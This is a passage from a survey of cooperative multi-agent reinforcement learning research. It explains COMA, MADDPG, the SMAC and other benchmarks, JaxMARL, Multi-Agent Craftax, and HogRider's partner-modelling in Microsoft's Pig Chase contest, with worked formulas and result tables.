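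Peng and colleagues also studied the information that the units passed along the chain in StarCraft, but could not identify any meaning in it. They could in a much simpler game, in which each agent sees one number and must guess the sum of all the agents' numbers. In that game, the signal an agent passed on rose with the total so far, which shows that the chain can carry useful information.

### COMA and credit for each unit

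In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) used TorchCraft and returned to agents that act on their own observations. Their method, abbreviated COMA, addresses the credit-assignment problem that comes with a shared reward.

COMA uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a second network called the critic estimates future reward from the full state and all units' actions. Each unit's policy receives only that unit's own observations and actions. The critic is not needed after training.

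For each unit i, COMA asks whether the action it took was better than what that unit would do on average in the same situation, with everyone else's actions unchanged. With the notation adapted to match the Dec-POMDP, the answer is the unit's advantage:

Advᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(b | τᵢ) × Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to unit i.

- Q(s, **a**) is the critic's estimate of the total discounted reward if the team takes joint action **a** in state s and then follows its current policies.
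- **a**₋ᵢ is the set of actions that the other units took. It stays fixed.
- τᵢ is everything unit i has observed and done so far.
- πᵢ(b | τᵢ) is the probability that unit i's policy chooses b after that history.
- The whole sum is the counterfactual baseline: what the critic expects if unit i chooses again from its own policy while the others do what they did.

Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

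Suppose two Marines can each attack or wait, and each currently attacks with probability 0.5. The critic's value estimate, Q, is 10 if both attack, 6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. In one step, the first Marine attacks and the second waits, so Q is 6.

- For the first Marine, the baseline keeps the second waiting: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Its advantage is 6 − 3 = **+3**.
- For the second Marine, the baseline keeps the first attacking: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Its advantage is 6 − 8 = **−2**.

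The first Marine becomes more likely to attack and the second less likely to wait. If the method had instead used one baseline for the whole team, averaged over both Marines' choices, that baseline would be (10 + 6 + 6 + 0)/4 = 5.5. Both Marines would then get +0.5, and training would encourage the second one to keep waiting, which is how a "lazy agent" can arise.

An older method, difference rewards, makes a similar comparison by rerunning the simulation with one agent's action replaced. It is hard to replay a moment in StarCraft, so COMA uses the critic's estimates instead. Those estimates may be inaccurate for combinations of actions that the team has rarely tried, which would make the comparison inaccurate too.

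COMA's baseline also changes only one unit's action at a time. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, if both hunters receive the sum of their payoffs, two stag hunters get 8, two hare hunters get 6, and one of each gets 3. If both have settled on hare and one tries stag, which it does with probability 0.1, its baseline is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 and its advantage is 3 − 5.7 = −2.7. COMA then makes that hunter less likely to try stag again, although both would gain by switching together. This fits the paper's convergence result, which guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

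#### What the units could see, and how often they won

Foerster and colleagues limited each unit's view to the firing range of its weapon. A unit could no longer attack a distant enemy by letting the game find the way there, and it could not tell whether an enemy had died or moved out of range. In battles of five Marines against five, units following a simple rule of running forward and focusing fire on one enemy at a time won 98% of the time with a full view, but 66% with the restricted one.

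All units received the same reward: damage inflicted minus half the damage taken, 10 points per kill, and 200 points plus the team's remaining health for a win. They also shared one set of network weights. The researchers trained each method 35 times. In the table, "central critic" means a critic that sees the full state but lacks the counterfactual baseline. The two middle columns show the better of two versions.

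| Battle (same units on each side) | Simple rule | Independent learners | Central critic | COMA, average | COMA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 35% | 56% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 5 Marines | 66% | 63% | 71% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 Wraiths | 70% | 57% | 76% | 82% | 98% |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots | 63% | 27% | 39% | 47% | 65% |

The central critic produced most of the improvement over independent learners in the smallest battle. The counterfactual baseline added four points there, which is within the margin of error, and ten points with five Marines. COMA was again the best learner in the mixed battle, but on average it did worse than the simple rule. This may be partly because Foerster and colleagues had tuned their settings on the five-Marine battle. The best COMA agents won 65% of the mixed battles and Usunier and colleagues' controller won 90%, although Foerster and colleagues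 describe COMA's best agents as competitive with controllers that see everything.

*Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) reported that independent learners that imitated their own past successes won more often than COMA in a similar set-up. The COMA figures came from the original COMA paper rather than a new run, so differences in the set-up may account for some of the gap. The result is still evidence that a team can do well in these battles without a central critic.

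### Larger armies without retraining

In *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Carion, Synnaeve and colleagues (2019) returned to a single controller with a full view and asked whether it could handle larger armies than it had trained with. They ran the experiments in Brood War, but in the main text they do not name the software that connected to it.

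The controller learned only which enemy each unit should attack, and the game's ordinary attack command did the rest. A network scored each pairing of a unit with an enemy, and one of three procedures turned the scores into orders:

- **Greedy:** each unit attacks the enemy with its highest score, whatever the others do.
- **Linear:** the program chooses the best assignment for the whole army, but limits the planned damage to each enemy to the health it has left.
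- **Quadratic:** the program also scores pairs of targets, so it can learn to concentrate the army or spread it out.

The Wraith battles show how much the joint choice mattered. With 15 Wraiths against 17, the greedy procedure won 30% of battles, the linear one 53% and the quadratic one 89%, compared with 81% for the best simple rule. All three procedures used the same kind of network to score one unit and one enemy at a time. They differed mainly in whether one unit's order depended on the others' orders. This comparison isolates coordination more directly than the other experiments do, although a single program coordinated the units.

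The quadratic controller also transferred well to larger Wraith battles. After training with 15 Wraiths against 17, it won 72% of battles with 60 against 67, while the best simple rule won 7%. With 80 against 82, it won 36% and the best rule won 32%. It transferred poorly to larger Marine battles, because Marines collide. After training with ten Marines on each side, it won only 6% of battles with 30 on each side, while the linear controller won 74% and the best rule won 69%.

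Central planning also takes time. With 80 units, the quadratic procedure needed just over half a second to choose orders. Carion and colleagues considered this fast enough for real-time play, but the program was supposed to issue orders every six frames, about a quarter of a second at normal speed.

Commanding more units is also a different skill from working with a new partner. In the larger armies, the same program chose every unit's orders, so no unit worked with a teammate that followed a different policy.

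### Does focused fire show coordination?

Units can focus their fire on one enemy, which looks like teamwork, without taking any notice of each other. If they all see the same enemies and each attacks the weakest, they will all pick the same target. In Usunier and colleagues' experiment, Marines following this rule won 96% of battles when five fought five, but only 10% when 15 fought 16, because too many of them chased the same enemy.

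The learned controllers had the same trouble. Q-learning taught the 15 Marines to focus their fire, but they bumped into one another on the way to the target and won 13% of their battles. The policy-gradient controller taught 15 Wraiths to attack one enemy together, although six shots were enough to kill it. The other nine were wasted, and this army won 14% of its battles. Both armies focused their fire but did not divide their targets sensibly.

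How much we can infer from focused fire depends on who makes the decisions. If one controller commands all the units, focused fire shows that the program has found a good joint plan, which sets a standard for what separate agents might achieve. But the units don't need to predict or understand each other. In Carion and colleagues' linear and quadratic procedures, the limit on overkill was part of the program, so the units' restraint is not evidence of learning.

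With **shared weights**, each unit runs its own copy of one network on its own observations. Execution is truly decentralised if the copies see different things and still choose actions that fit together. But each unit is working with near-duplicates of itself, so two units that see the same enemies will tend to choose the same target even if neither can see the other. COMA gives each copy an identity number so that they can behave differently, but they still share one set of weights.

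With **separate policies**, the units share no weights, so any agreement between them must come from training together or from what they observe. Cooperation between such units is better evidence that different agents can learn to cooperate, but it does not show that they would cooperate with agents they did not train with. There are also fewer clear examples than the word "independent" suggests, because some learners described this way share weights. The "independent" learners in the COMA paper do, and Peng and colleagues' independent baseline trains a model for one agent and then uses it to control each unit.

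None of the five papers' main results show what happens when a unit can no longer see its teammates or gets a teammate from a different training run, although TorchCraft allows both tests. The nearest evidence is that COMA won 81% of its battles with five Marines, compared with 66% for a focused-fire rule under the same restricted view. The team had learned something beyond that rule, but it could have been better positioning, memory or attention to teammates.

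The conclusions are also limited because the enemy, like the Go program built into Gym, follows a fixed policy whose weaknesses a team can learn. Taking turns as bait worked for the Dragoons because the Ultralisk kept turning to a new attacker. An opponent that ignored the bait might have defeated them.

The units also never had a conflict of interest, because training in every experiment maximised one total reward for the whole team. A unit that drew enemy fire and died lost nothing if the team won, so it had no reason to leave the risk to others. These battles can therefore reveal coordination failures, but they can't show how agents behave when they stand to gain at a teammate's expense.

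### StarCraft II and SMAC

By 2019, it was difficult to compare win rates across these papers. Usunier and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and both Oxford teams all used battles of five Marines against five, but TorchCraft left experimenters to choose the units' views, commands and rewards, and the teams chose differently. A simple focused-fire rule won between 66% and 98% of battles, depending on the set-up.

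*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, usually called SMAC, to fix this. SMAC uses StarCraft II, the sequel to the game TorchCraft uses, and connects to it through an interface that DeepMind developed with Blizzard, the game's publisher. Four of the five researchers who wrote the COMA paper worked on SMAC, including Nantas Nardelli, who had also co-written the TorchCraft paper.

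SMAC consists of 14 battles, with between two and 27 units on the learning side. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a revised version of the benchmark, divides them into three groups:

- In **symmetric** battles, both sides have the same units, such as three Stalkers (which shoot) and five Zealots each.
- In **asymmetric** battles, the enemy has one or more extra units, as when five Marines face six.
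- **Micro-trick** battles require a particular tactic. In one, six Zealots must block a narrow passage to hold off 24 Zerglings. In another, three Stalkers must keep retreating from five Zealots while shooting at them.

A separate agent controls each unit. It sees units within a distance of nine and can shoot at enemies within six, so it has to approach an enemy before firing. For each visible unit, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It also sees the last actions of visible allies and some of the surrounding terrain. Agents cannot distinguish a teammate outside this range from a dead one, and they cannot send each other messages. They may use the full state and share weights during training, but in tests each must act on its own history of observations and actions.

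Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers not to change the maps, the enemy script or the time limits, and to report the median of several training runs. By default, all agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory. They can instead receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives them much less guidance.

QMIX was the best method overall in the first results. It learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. It won more than 95% of the time in each of the five easiest battles, but made real progress in only two of the five hardest. COMA did worse overall than independent Q-learning. The researchers attributed this to COMA's type of learning, which needs more experience, so the result does not show that its way of assigning credit was wrong. A rule that focused all fire on the closest enemy did poorly across the benchmark, which suggests that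 focused fire alone was no longer enough.

QMIX agents needed memory in only some battles. Without it, they did well when three Stalkers and five Zealots fought an identical army, but they could not learn to retreat and shoot effectively when three Stalkers faced five Zealots. An average over all 14 battles therefore combines results from tasks that require quite different skills.

SMAC replaced TorchCraft in this research, probably because it came with ready-made tasks, rules and a scoring method. Its developers also released PyMARL, a collection of learning methods that other researchers could run and modify. They said that the field lacked a standard benchmark for cooperative teams, and did not present SMAC as a replacement for TorchCraft.

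Researchers were still using SMAC in 2025. *Shapley Machine* (2025) uses four of its battles to study agents that must work with teammates they do not control. The paper describes one battle as three Stalkers against five Zealots but gives it SMAC's name for the symmetric battle with both kinds of unit on each side, so readers could confuse the two. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) uses both SMAC and SMACv2, and its SMAC enemy is the built-in script at difficulty level seven, as in 2019. Researchers also still use Brood War, though Pluto, which has a single network, does not continue this work on teams.

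## Training experiments behind the Gym interface

Gym came without a cooperative task, so researchers built their own in its style. Most of these tasks are far simpler than a StarCraft battle. An agent may be a dot on a plane or a robot on a small grid, and the reward rule can be stated in one sentence. This simplicity makes it easier to work out why a team fails.

### The particle environment

The best-known example is the multi-agent particle environment, which began with *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), a study of whether agents would invent a language. The agents move around a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each has a private goal, such as getting another agent to a certain landmark, and all share a reward. They can also broadcast initially meaningless symbols from a vocabulary of up to 20. After training, the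 agents used separate symbols for landmarks, actions and one another. The symbol for "go" usually came first, because the listener could set off before hearing where to go. The researchers trained the agents without trial and error, using a differentiable model of the world to calculate directly how each change to the policy would affect the reward.

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) turned this world into a set of reinforcement-learning tasks. The table describes three of them, with details from the online guide *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*.

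| Task | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative navigation** (three agents, three landmarks) | Own position and velocity; relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks | Stay still or move in one of four directions | Shared: minus the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions |
| **Speaker and listener** (three landmarks, one of them the goal) | Speaker: only the colour of the goal. Listener: own velocity, the landmarks and the speaker's symbol | Speaker: one of three symbols. Listener: the same five moves | Shared: minus the listener's distance from the goal |
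| **Pursuit** (three predators, one faster prey) | Own position and velocity; relative positions of the others and of two obstacles. Predators also see the prey's velocity | The same five moves | Predators share a reward for each collision with the prey, which loses reward for it |

The speaker only has to pass on what it sees, but the pair must first agree on a code. Any of the six ways to match three symbols with three colours works equally well if both agents use the same one. Early in training, the speaker may choose a suitable symbol and still lose reward because the listener goes the wrong way. Lowe and colleagues found that, with standard methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. The speaker's choice of symbol then no longer affects the reward, so the speaker isn't pushed towards a consistent code that the listener could learn to follow.

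### MADDPG

Lowe and colleagues' remedy was MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an early method of centralised training with decentralised execution. Each agent i has two networks. Its actor is its policy, and chooses an action from the agent's own observation. Its critic, Qᵢ, estimates the agent's total discounted reward from **x**, which contains every agent's observation, and from every agent's action. Training repeats these steps:

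1. Each agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise so that it explores.
2. A replay memory stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards, along with the observations that followed.
3. The program draws a batch of stored steps. For each agent, it calculates a target, y = rᵢ + γQᵢ(**x**′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ), where **x**′ is what the agents observed next and each a′ is what that agent's policy would do in response.
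4. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error, (y − Qᵢ(**x**, a₁, …, aₙ))².
5. It puts the actor's present choice in place of agent i's stored action, leaves the other agents' actions alone, and adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
6. The networks used in step 3 are slow-moving copies of the actors and critics. They move 1% of the way towards the current versions, which keeps the target steady.

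After training, only the actors are needed.

Giving the critic the teammates' actions helps with the replay problem that Foerster and colleagues met in StarCraft, where old steps misled an agent because its teammates had since changed. The critic can still learn from an old step because the same joint action in the same state leads to the same results, however the policies have changed. The target in step 3 still depends on what teammates will do next, so it changes as they learn. Unlike COMA, which has one critic for the whole team, MADDPG gives each agent its own critic and can therefore train agents with different rewards, such as predators and prey.

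The paper is also the source of the formal result, mentioned earlier, that useful learning steps become exponentially rarer as a team grows. Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns a reward only if all choose 1. A basic policy-gradient learner takes a step in the right direction with probability (1/2)ᴺ, which is one in four for two agents and about one in a thousand for ten. In the remaining episodes, the agents don't learn anything wrong. They earn no reward and learn nothing. (The paper states the result for a reward whenever all choices match, but its proof uses the version given here.)

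#### Results against independent learners

The clearest result comes from the speaker and listener task, where the listener reached the goal in 84.0% of test episodes after 25,000 training episodes with MADDPG. With five methods that trained the agents independently, the success rate ranged from 13.6% to 32.0%, and the highest was for DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. A listener that ignored the speaker and went to a random landmark would be right a third of the time, so even DDPG's result is no evidence of communication.

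In cooperative navigation, MADDPG reduced collisions from 0.375 to 0.209 per episode with three agents, and from 1.585 to 1.366 with six. The agents' average distance from the landmarks was about 5% shorter with three agents and almost unchanged with six.

The pursuit results are harder to read. Lowe and colleagues contrast MADDPG predators chasing DDPG prey (16.1 touches per episode) with DDPG predators chasing MADDPG prey (10.3), which changes both sides at once. The fairer comparison keeps the prey the same:

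- Against DDPG prey, MADDPG predators made 16.1 touches and DDPG predators 9.4.
- Against MADDPG prey, they made 11.0 and 10.3.
- When the MADDPG prey was twice as fast as the predators, the DDPG predators did better, with 0.298 touches to 0.202.

Each navigation and pursuit result rests on only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Lowe and colleagues also gave each agent two or three alternative policies and picked one at random for each episode, so that no agent could rely on a single opponent's habits. This made agents stronger against opponents, but teammates always used the same policy within an episode, so they got no practice with a partner who behaved differently.

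These are small networks from 2017, and Amato notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although the centralised critic has become common.

### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

A new method usually looks good in its own paper, on tasks that its developers picked. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine existing methods on 25 tasks from five families. Three of the families were the particle environment, SMAC and a pair of simple matrix games. The researchers released the other two themselves:

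- In **level-based foraging**, agents on a grid collect food. Every agent and every item has a level, and agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's. They can move in four directions or try to load an adjacent item. In most versions they see the whole grid, and in others only the squares nearby. The reward depends on the level of the food collected.
- In the **multi-robot warehouse**, robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them to a workstation and put them back. A robot can turn left, turn right, go forward, or load or unload a shelf. It sees only the 3 × 3 square around itself. The team earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and nothing for the many steps before it. A robot carrying a shelf has to keep to the corridors, where it can meet another coming the other way.

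All agents in a task received the same reward. Three of the nine methods trained each agent independently. IQL uses Q-learning, while IA2C and IPPO use an actor and a critic. MAA2C is the same as IA2C, and MAPPO the same as IPPO, except that the critic sees the full state during training, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the central critic. The other four methods were MADDPG, COMA, QMIX and VDN. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' separate values.

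The table gives the best average return over five training runs for some of the tasks. Higher is better, and returns in different rows aren't comparable.

| Task | IQL | IA2C / MAA2C | IPPO / MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −18.4 | −12.6 / −10.7 | −13.1 / −10.7 | −11.6 |
| Cooperative navigation | −132.6 | −134.4 / −129.9 | −133.9 / −133.5 | −126.6 |
| SMAC, 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 21.2 | 4.4 / 6.7 | 19.4 / 18.2 | 16.0 |
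| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 0.3 | 8.2 / 8.4 | 20.2 / 21.2 | 0.1 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 0.7 | 26.3 / 32.5 | 31.8 / 49.4 | 0.3 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.1 | 6.5 / 10.3 | 19.8 / 27.0 | 0.1 |

IA2C, an independent learning method, was the best or statistically level with the best in all seven foraging tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that when every agent sees the whole grid, a central critic has no extra information to use. An agent can also do quite well by walking to food, especially when others are nearby, and trying to load it until it disappears. A good foraging score therefore doesn't show that the agents planned around each other.

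The central critic mattered more in the warehouse, where MAPPO clearly beat IPPO in both warehouses when there were four robots. With two robots, it made almost no difference. The researchers' explanation is that two robots rarely get stuck in the narrow passages, while four need to account for robots they can't see.

IA2C also scored about as well as MADDPG (−13.6) in the speaker and listener task, where Lowe and colleagues had found a wide gap between MADDPG and independent learners. But IA2C trained for 20 million steps and MADDPG for two million, because Papoudakis and colleagues gave ten times as many steps to every method that uses each step only once instead of storing it for replay. Independent learners can evidently find a code with enough practice. IQL, which relies on replay, did worse.

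In these results, as in the COMA paper, even the independent learners shared one set of network weights, so each agent also learned from its teammates' experience. Average returns fell in every family except the matrix games when each agent had its own weights. COMA was among the weakest methods in most tasks because its estimates of each agent's contribution varied so much.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* repeated the comparison in 2025 with 11 methods and harder tasks. With eight agents foraging on a 25 × 25 grid, MAA2C scored 0.52 and QMIX 0.02. Several methods that had led on StarCraft did worse than older ones, and none of the 11 learned to work in a ring-shaped kitchen from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup. The researchers mostly used published settings instead of tuning each method for each task, which may explain some of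 the failures. They tested no independent learners, so their results don't show whether independent learning still performs well on harder tasks.

### What a small task can isolate

The advantage of a small task is that a researcher can change one rule and see whether the team still works. One of Papoudakis and colleagues' matrix games shows this well. Two agents each choose one of three options:

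- If one chooses the first and the other the third, the team earns 10.
- If both choose the second, it earns 2.
- If both choose the first, or both the third, it earns k, which is zero or a penalty.
- Any other combination earns nothing.

With k at 0, all nine methods earned the maximum of 250 over 25 rounds, or just under it. With k at −25 or lower, all nine settled on the second option and earned about 50. As in the stag hunt, agents that start out choosing at random turn to the safe option. Against a partner who chooses at random, the first option yields (k + 0 + 10)/3 on average and the second yields 2/3, so the first is better only if k is above −8. At −25 it yields −5. The agents can see the full state of the game and share the same reward, so the penalty alone was enough to stop every method from finding the best joint plan.

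Lowe and colleagues similarly found that communication was difficult for standard policy-gradient methods because the agents had to learn a code and the way to a changing destination at the same time. The methods did learn a code when the listener only had to name the colour, in a single step, and when the agents and landmarks always started in the same, evenly spaced positions.

Changing the reward can also change the kind of cooperation a team learns. In another of their tasks, two agents share a reward when either gets close to a target landmark, and lose reward when an adversary does. The adversary doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target. The reward has no term for deception, but agents trained with MADDPG learned to deceive the adversary by occupying both landmarks, because this increased their reward. An adversary trained with DDPG reached the target in 16.4% of episodes against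 them, compared with 38.6% against a pair trained with DDPG.

Removing information has less predictable effects. When Mordatch and Abbeel took away the symbols, their agents pointed and guided one another instead. When those signals were also unavailable, some agents pushed their partners to the destination. Blocking one channel therefore may not stop coordination.

Even so, these agents could only use the actions the researchers had provided. They couldn't open a new communication channel, leave a note for later or bring in another agent. With a vocabulary of three or even 20 symbols, an agent can name a landmark but can hardly negotiate or make a promise. The tasks are also short, so they provide little evidence about plans that must stay coherent over thousands of steps.

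### Faster simulation

Papoudakis and colleagues' comparison took 138,916 hours of processor time, or nearly 16 years on a single core, not counting the search for good settings. In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote the particle environment and several other tasks to run on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of copies at once. A single copy of cooperative navigation runs slower this way, at about 5,500 steps a second compared with 83,000 for the original, but 10,000 copies together reach 40 million steps a second. Rutherford and colleagues completed 1,024 QMIX training runs on a particle task in 198 seconds, while one run with the older PyMARL software took 70 minutes.

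The main benefit is better evidence. With 1,024 runs instead of five, the uncertainty in an average is about 14 times smaller, so researchers can tell a real difference from a lucky run. They can also test in more environments. Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 papers, half of which used only one.

Running a task faster does not make it a better test of cooperation, and a rewritten task may differ from the original. SMAX, JaxMARL's replacement for SMAC, imitates the battles without running StarCraft II, and its enemy is harder to exploit, so SMAX and SMAC scores aren't interchangeable.

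### Multi-Agent Craftax

The extra speed also makes longer tasks practical. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) adapts Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine increasingly dangerous levels. A successful run takes tens of thousands of steps, whereas episodes in earlier cooperative benchmarks usually last fewer than a thousand.

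Their first version, Craftax-MA, simply adds more players. Since one person can finish the original game alone, it doesn't force them to cooperate. The second version, Craftax-Coop, does this by giving three agents different roles:

- The **Miner** digs for stone and ores and is the only one who can make pickaxes and torches.
- The **Forager** is the only one who can collect food and water, which the others need to survive.
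- The **Warrior** does double damage and is the only one who can make the better swords.

Agents trade to get materials they can't collect themselves. An agent broadcasts a request for a material, such as stone, and for the next ten steps any other agent can hand it over from any distance. To make a stone sword, the Warrior has to get stone from the Miner. Agents can also injure teammates by accident and revive dead ones. The whole team receives a reward the first time each agent completes an achievement.

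Teams of different sizes trained with MAPPO for a billion steps in Craftax-MA all earned less than 15% of the maximum reward. Larger teams did worse per agent. The gap narrowed when each agent received its own reward, which suggests credit assignment was part of the problem. Larger teams also collected less food, water and stone per agent, so competition for resources may have contributed.

Al Omari and colleagues compared three methods in Craftax-Coop: MAPPO, IPPO and PQN, a newer form of Q-learning that they combined with VDN. The three finished with similar scores. MAPPO's was the lowest, although its agents cooperated best on trading and crafting, with the most trades and the most stone swords. PQN's agents made no stone swords. The researchers argue from results like these that popular multi-agent methods are overfitted to a few environments. That is a strong conclusion from three training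 runs per method, especially as they took MAPPO's settings from a single-agent version of the game and reduced the number of parallel environments to save memory.

Most agents died of hunger or thirst. Going without water does no harm until many steps later, so an agent has trouble connecting the harm to its cause. When the researchers added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and subtracted 0.1 for each unit lost, scores rose noticeably. Longer training helped much less. MAPPO gained only 2% of the maximum reward between one billion and five billion steps, and at the end fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third of the nine levels.

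Al Omari and colleagues say their experiments are limited to small groups and future work should go beyond four agents, although the environment has no upper limit. They also fixed the roles and the ways of trading in advance, so an agent can ask for stone but can't offer anything in return or agree to a longer plan. *An Efficient Open World Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already adapted a simpler version of Craftax for agents that pursue their own goals. Al Omari and colleagues plan to add a text version so that language models can play. Alem, another benchmark for open-ended coordination, already has both kinds of interface, according to *Alem RL Baselines*, a collection of 120 policies trained on it.

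## Trials with unfamiliar partners, artificial and human

In most of the training experiments above, agents were tested with the same partners they had trained with. Two contests that Microsoft ran on Malmo, in 2017 and 2018, instead paired each entry with agents that its developers had not written. Other researchers have since paired agents with people, and DeepMind has built a large benchmark that tests agents with new partners.

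### Pig Chase

The first contest was Microsoft Research's *Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* (2017). Its organisers invited teams from universities and non-profit institutes to write an agent that could score well with a range of partners, artificial or human.

The task was Pig Chase, a stag hunt played on a map. Two agents and a pig share a small pen with exits on the left and right. The map is a 9 × 9 grid, but walls and obstacles leave only 21 squares where the agents can stand. The agents alternate moves, and each move can be a step forward, a left turn or a right turn.

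- Catching the pig earns each agent 25 points. Blocks and agents must surround the pig completely, which normally takes both agents, although one can do it alone if the pig wanders into an exit.
- The first agent to leave through an exit earns 5 points, and the other earns nothing.
- Every move costs the agent a point.
- The game ends with a catch or an exit, or after 25 moves or about 100 seconds.

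Microsoft also supplied the partner, which was one of two types of program. On average, three games in four used a "Focused" agent, which always took the shortest path to the pig. The rest used a "Random" agent, which chose among the three moves with equal probability. The partner's type stayed the same throughout a game, and the other player had to work out which it was.

If moves carried no penalty, the stag-hunt rule would favor chasing whenever the chance of a catch, p, was above 5/25, or one fifth. The one-point penalty per move raises that threshold. Suppose the exit is three moves away and a chase takes ten moves whether or not it succeeds. Leaving then yields 5 − 3 = 2 points and chasing yields 25p − 10 on average, so chasing is better only if p is above 12/25, or 48%. An agent that knows it has a Random partner may therefore do best to leave early.

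### How HogRider read its partner

In *HogRider*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe the agent with the highest reported score among 81 teams. They first tried ordinary Q-learning without distinguishing between the two types of partner, but it worked poorly. HogRider instead estimates the probability that its partner is Random and updates that estimate after each of the partner's moves.

This was harder than it sounds, because about a quarter of the moves that the simulator reported were wrong. Xiong and colleagues built that error rate into Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With the notation slightly changed, the new belief that the partner is of type T, after a report of move a, is

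P(T | a) = P(T) × [(1 − u) × P(a | T) + u × P(a | error)] / P(a),

where

- P(T) is the belief before the report, which starts at 0.25 for Random and 0.75 for Focused;
- u is the chance that a report is wrong, about 0.25;
- P(a | T) is the probability that a partner of type T makes move a in this position;
- P(a | error) is the probability that a wrong report shows move a;
- P(a) is the average of the square bracket over both types, weighted by the current beliefs.

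Suppose the partner is facing the pig with a clear path ahead, so a Focused agent would certainly step forward, but the simulator reports a left turn. Xiong and colleagues do not give a value for P(a | error), so this example assumes that a wrong report is equally likely to show any of the three moves.

- For a Random partner, the bracket is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/3.
- For a Focused partner, it is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/12.
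- P(a) is 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75 × 1/12 = 7/48.
- The belief that the partner is Random becomes (0.25 × 1/3)/(7/48) = 4/7, or about **0.57**.

A Focused agent never turns left here, so without the correction for wrong reports, the belief would have jumped to 1 and no later evidence could have lowered it.

HogRider also limits how much each update can change the belief. In the example, the belief grew by a factor of 0.57/0.25, or about 2.29. A squashing function keeps this factor between 1/2 and 2. Here it reduces the factor to tanh(2.29 − 1) + 1 ≈ 1.86, so the belief rises to 0.46 instead of 0.57. If the next report shows the partner stepping forward along the path, the same calculation lowers the belief to about 0.28.

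Plain Bayesian updating recognised 96% of Random partners but only 58% of Focused ones, presumably because a few false reports were enough to make a Focused agent look random. HogRider's version recognised 86% of Random partners and 96% of Focused ones. Its score rose from 2.456 to 2.752 points per move.

#### Chase or exit

Xiong and colleagues trained HogRider separately with each type of partner and stored the results in two tables. Each table estimates the score for each of four options: chase the pig or head for the exit, either at once or after a wait, usually of three seconds. The estimates depend on how far each agent is from the pig, how far HogRider is from the nearest exit, how many moves it has made, and whether closing off the pig's position takes one agent, takes two, or is impossible. HogRider uses the Random table when its belief that the partner is Random reaches a set threshold,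 and the Focused table otherwise. It then takes the option with the highest estimate. Averaging the two tables, weighted by the belief, scored lower, at 2.527.

The researchers filled in the tables beforehand with estimates from a decision tree based on their own reasoning about the game. Each game took several seconds in Minecraft, so learning everything by trial and error would have taken days. Starting from these estimates, HogRider scored 10.9% more with Focused partners.

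The option to wait exploits the scoring, which deducts points for moves but not for time. The pig keeps wandering while the agents stand still, so when it is out in the open, HogRider can wait for it to drift somewhere easier to catch, which raises the score without improving teamwork.

#### The margins

| Player | Average points per move | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| HogRider | 2.752 | 2.55 |
| The Danish Puppeteers | 2.435 | 2.88 |
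| Ten PhD candidates | 2.149 | 2.83 |
| Bacon Gulch | 1.681 | 2.18 |
| Village People | 1.618 | 2.05 |
| AASMA | 0.591 | 1.07 |

HogRider beat the runner-up by 13% and the PhD candidates by 28%. The candidates played in HogRider's place, not alongside it, so the comparison doesn't show how well HogRider would work with a person. Its lead over the other teams depended heavily on detecting the false reports. With plain Bayesian updating, it would have scored about the same as the Danish Puppeteers.

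Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche, who announced the winners for Microsoft, wrote that many approaches achieved very similar game scores and none was clearly superior. But the top score in the table is more than four times the fifth, which is hard to reconcile with their account. The leaderboard may have measured something else, such as points per game. The prizes also did not depend on scores alone. Under the rules, the judges gave equal weight to originality, game score, code quality and public votes on GitHub, and HogRider came first in only one of the two prize lists.

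HogRider is a pair of lookup tables from 2017, so its score is of historical interest. Its design is still instructive because readers can inspect every step from observing a partner to deciding whether to help. Xiong and colleagues left partners of unknown types and pens with a different layout for future work.

### MARLÖ

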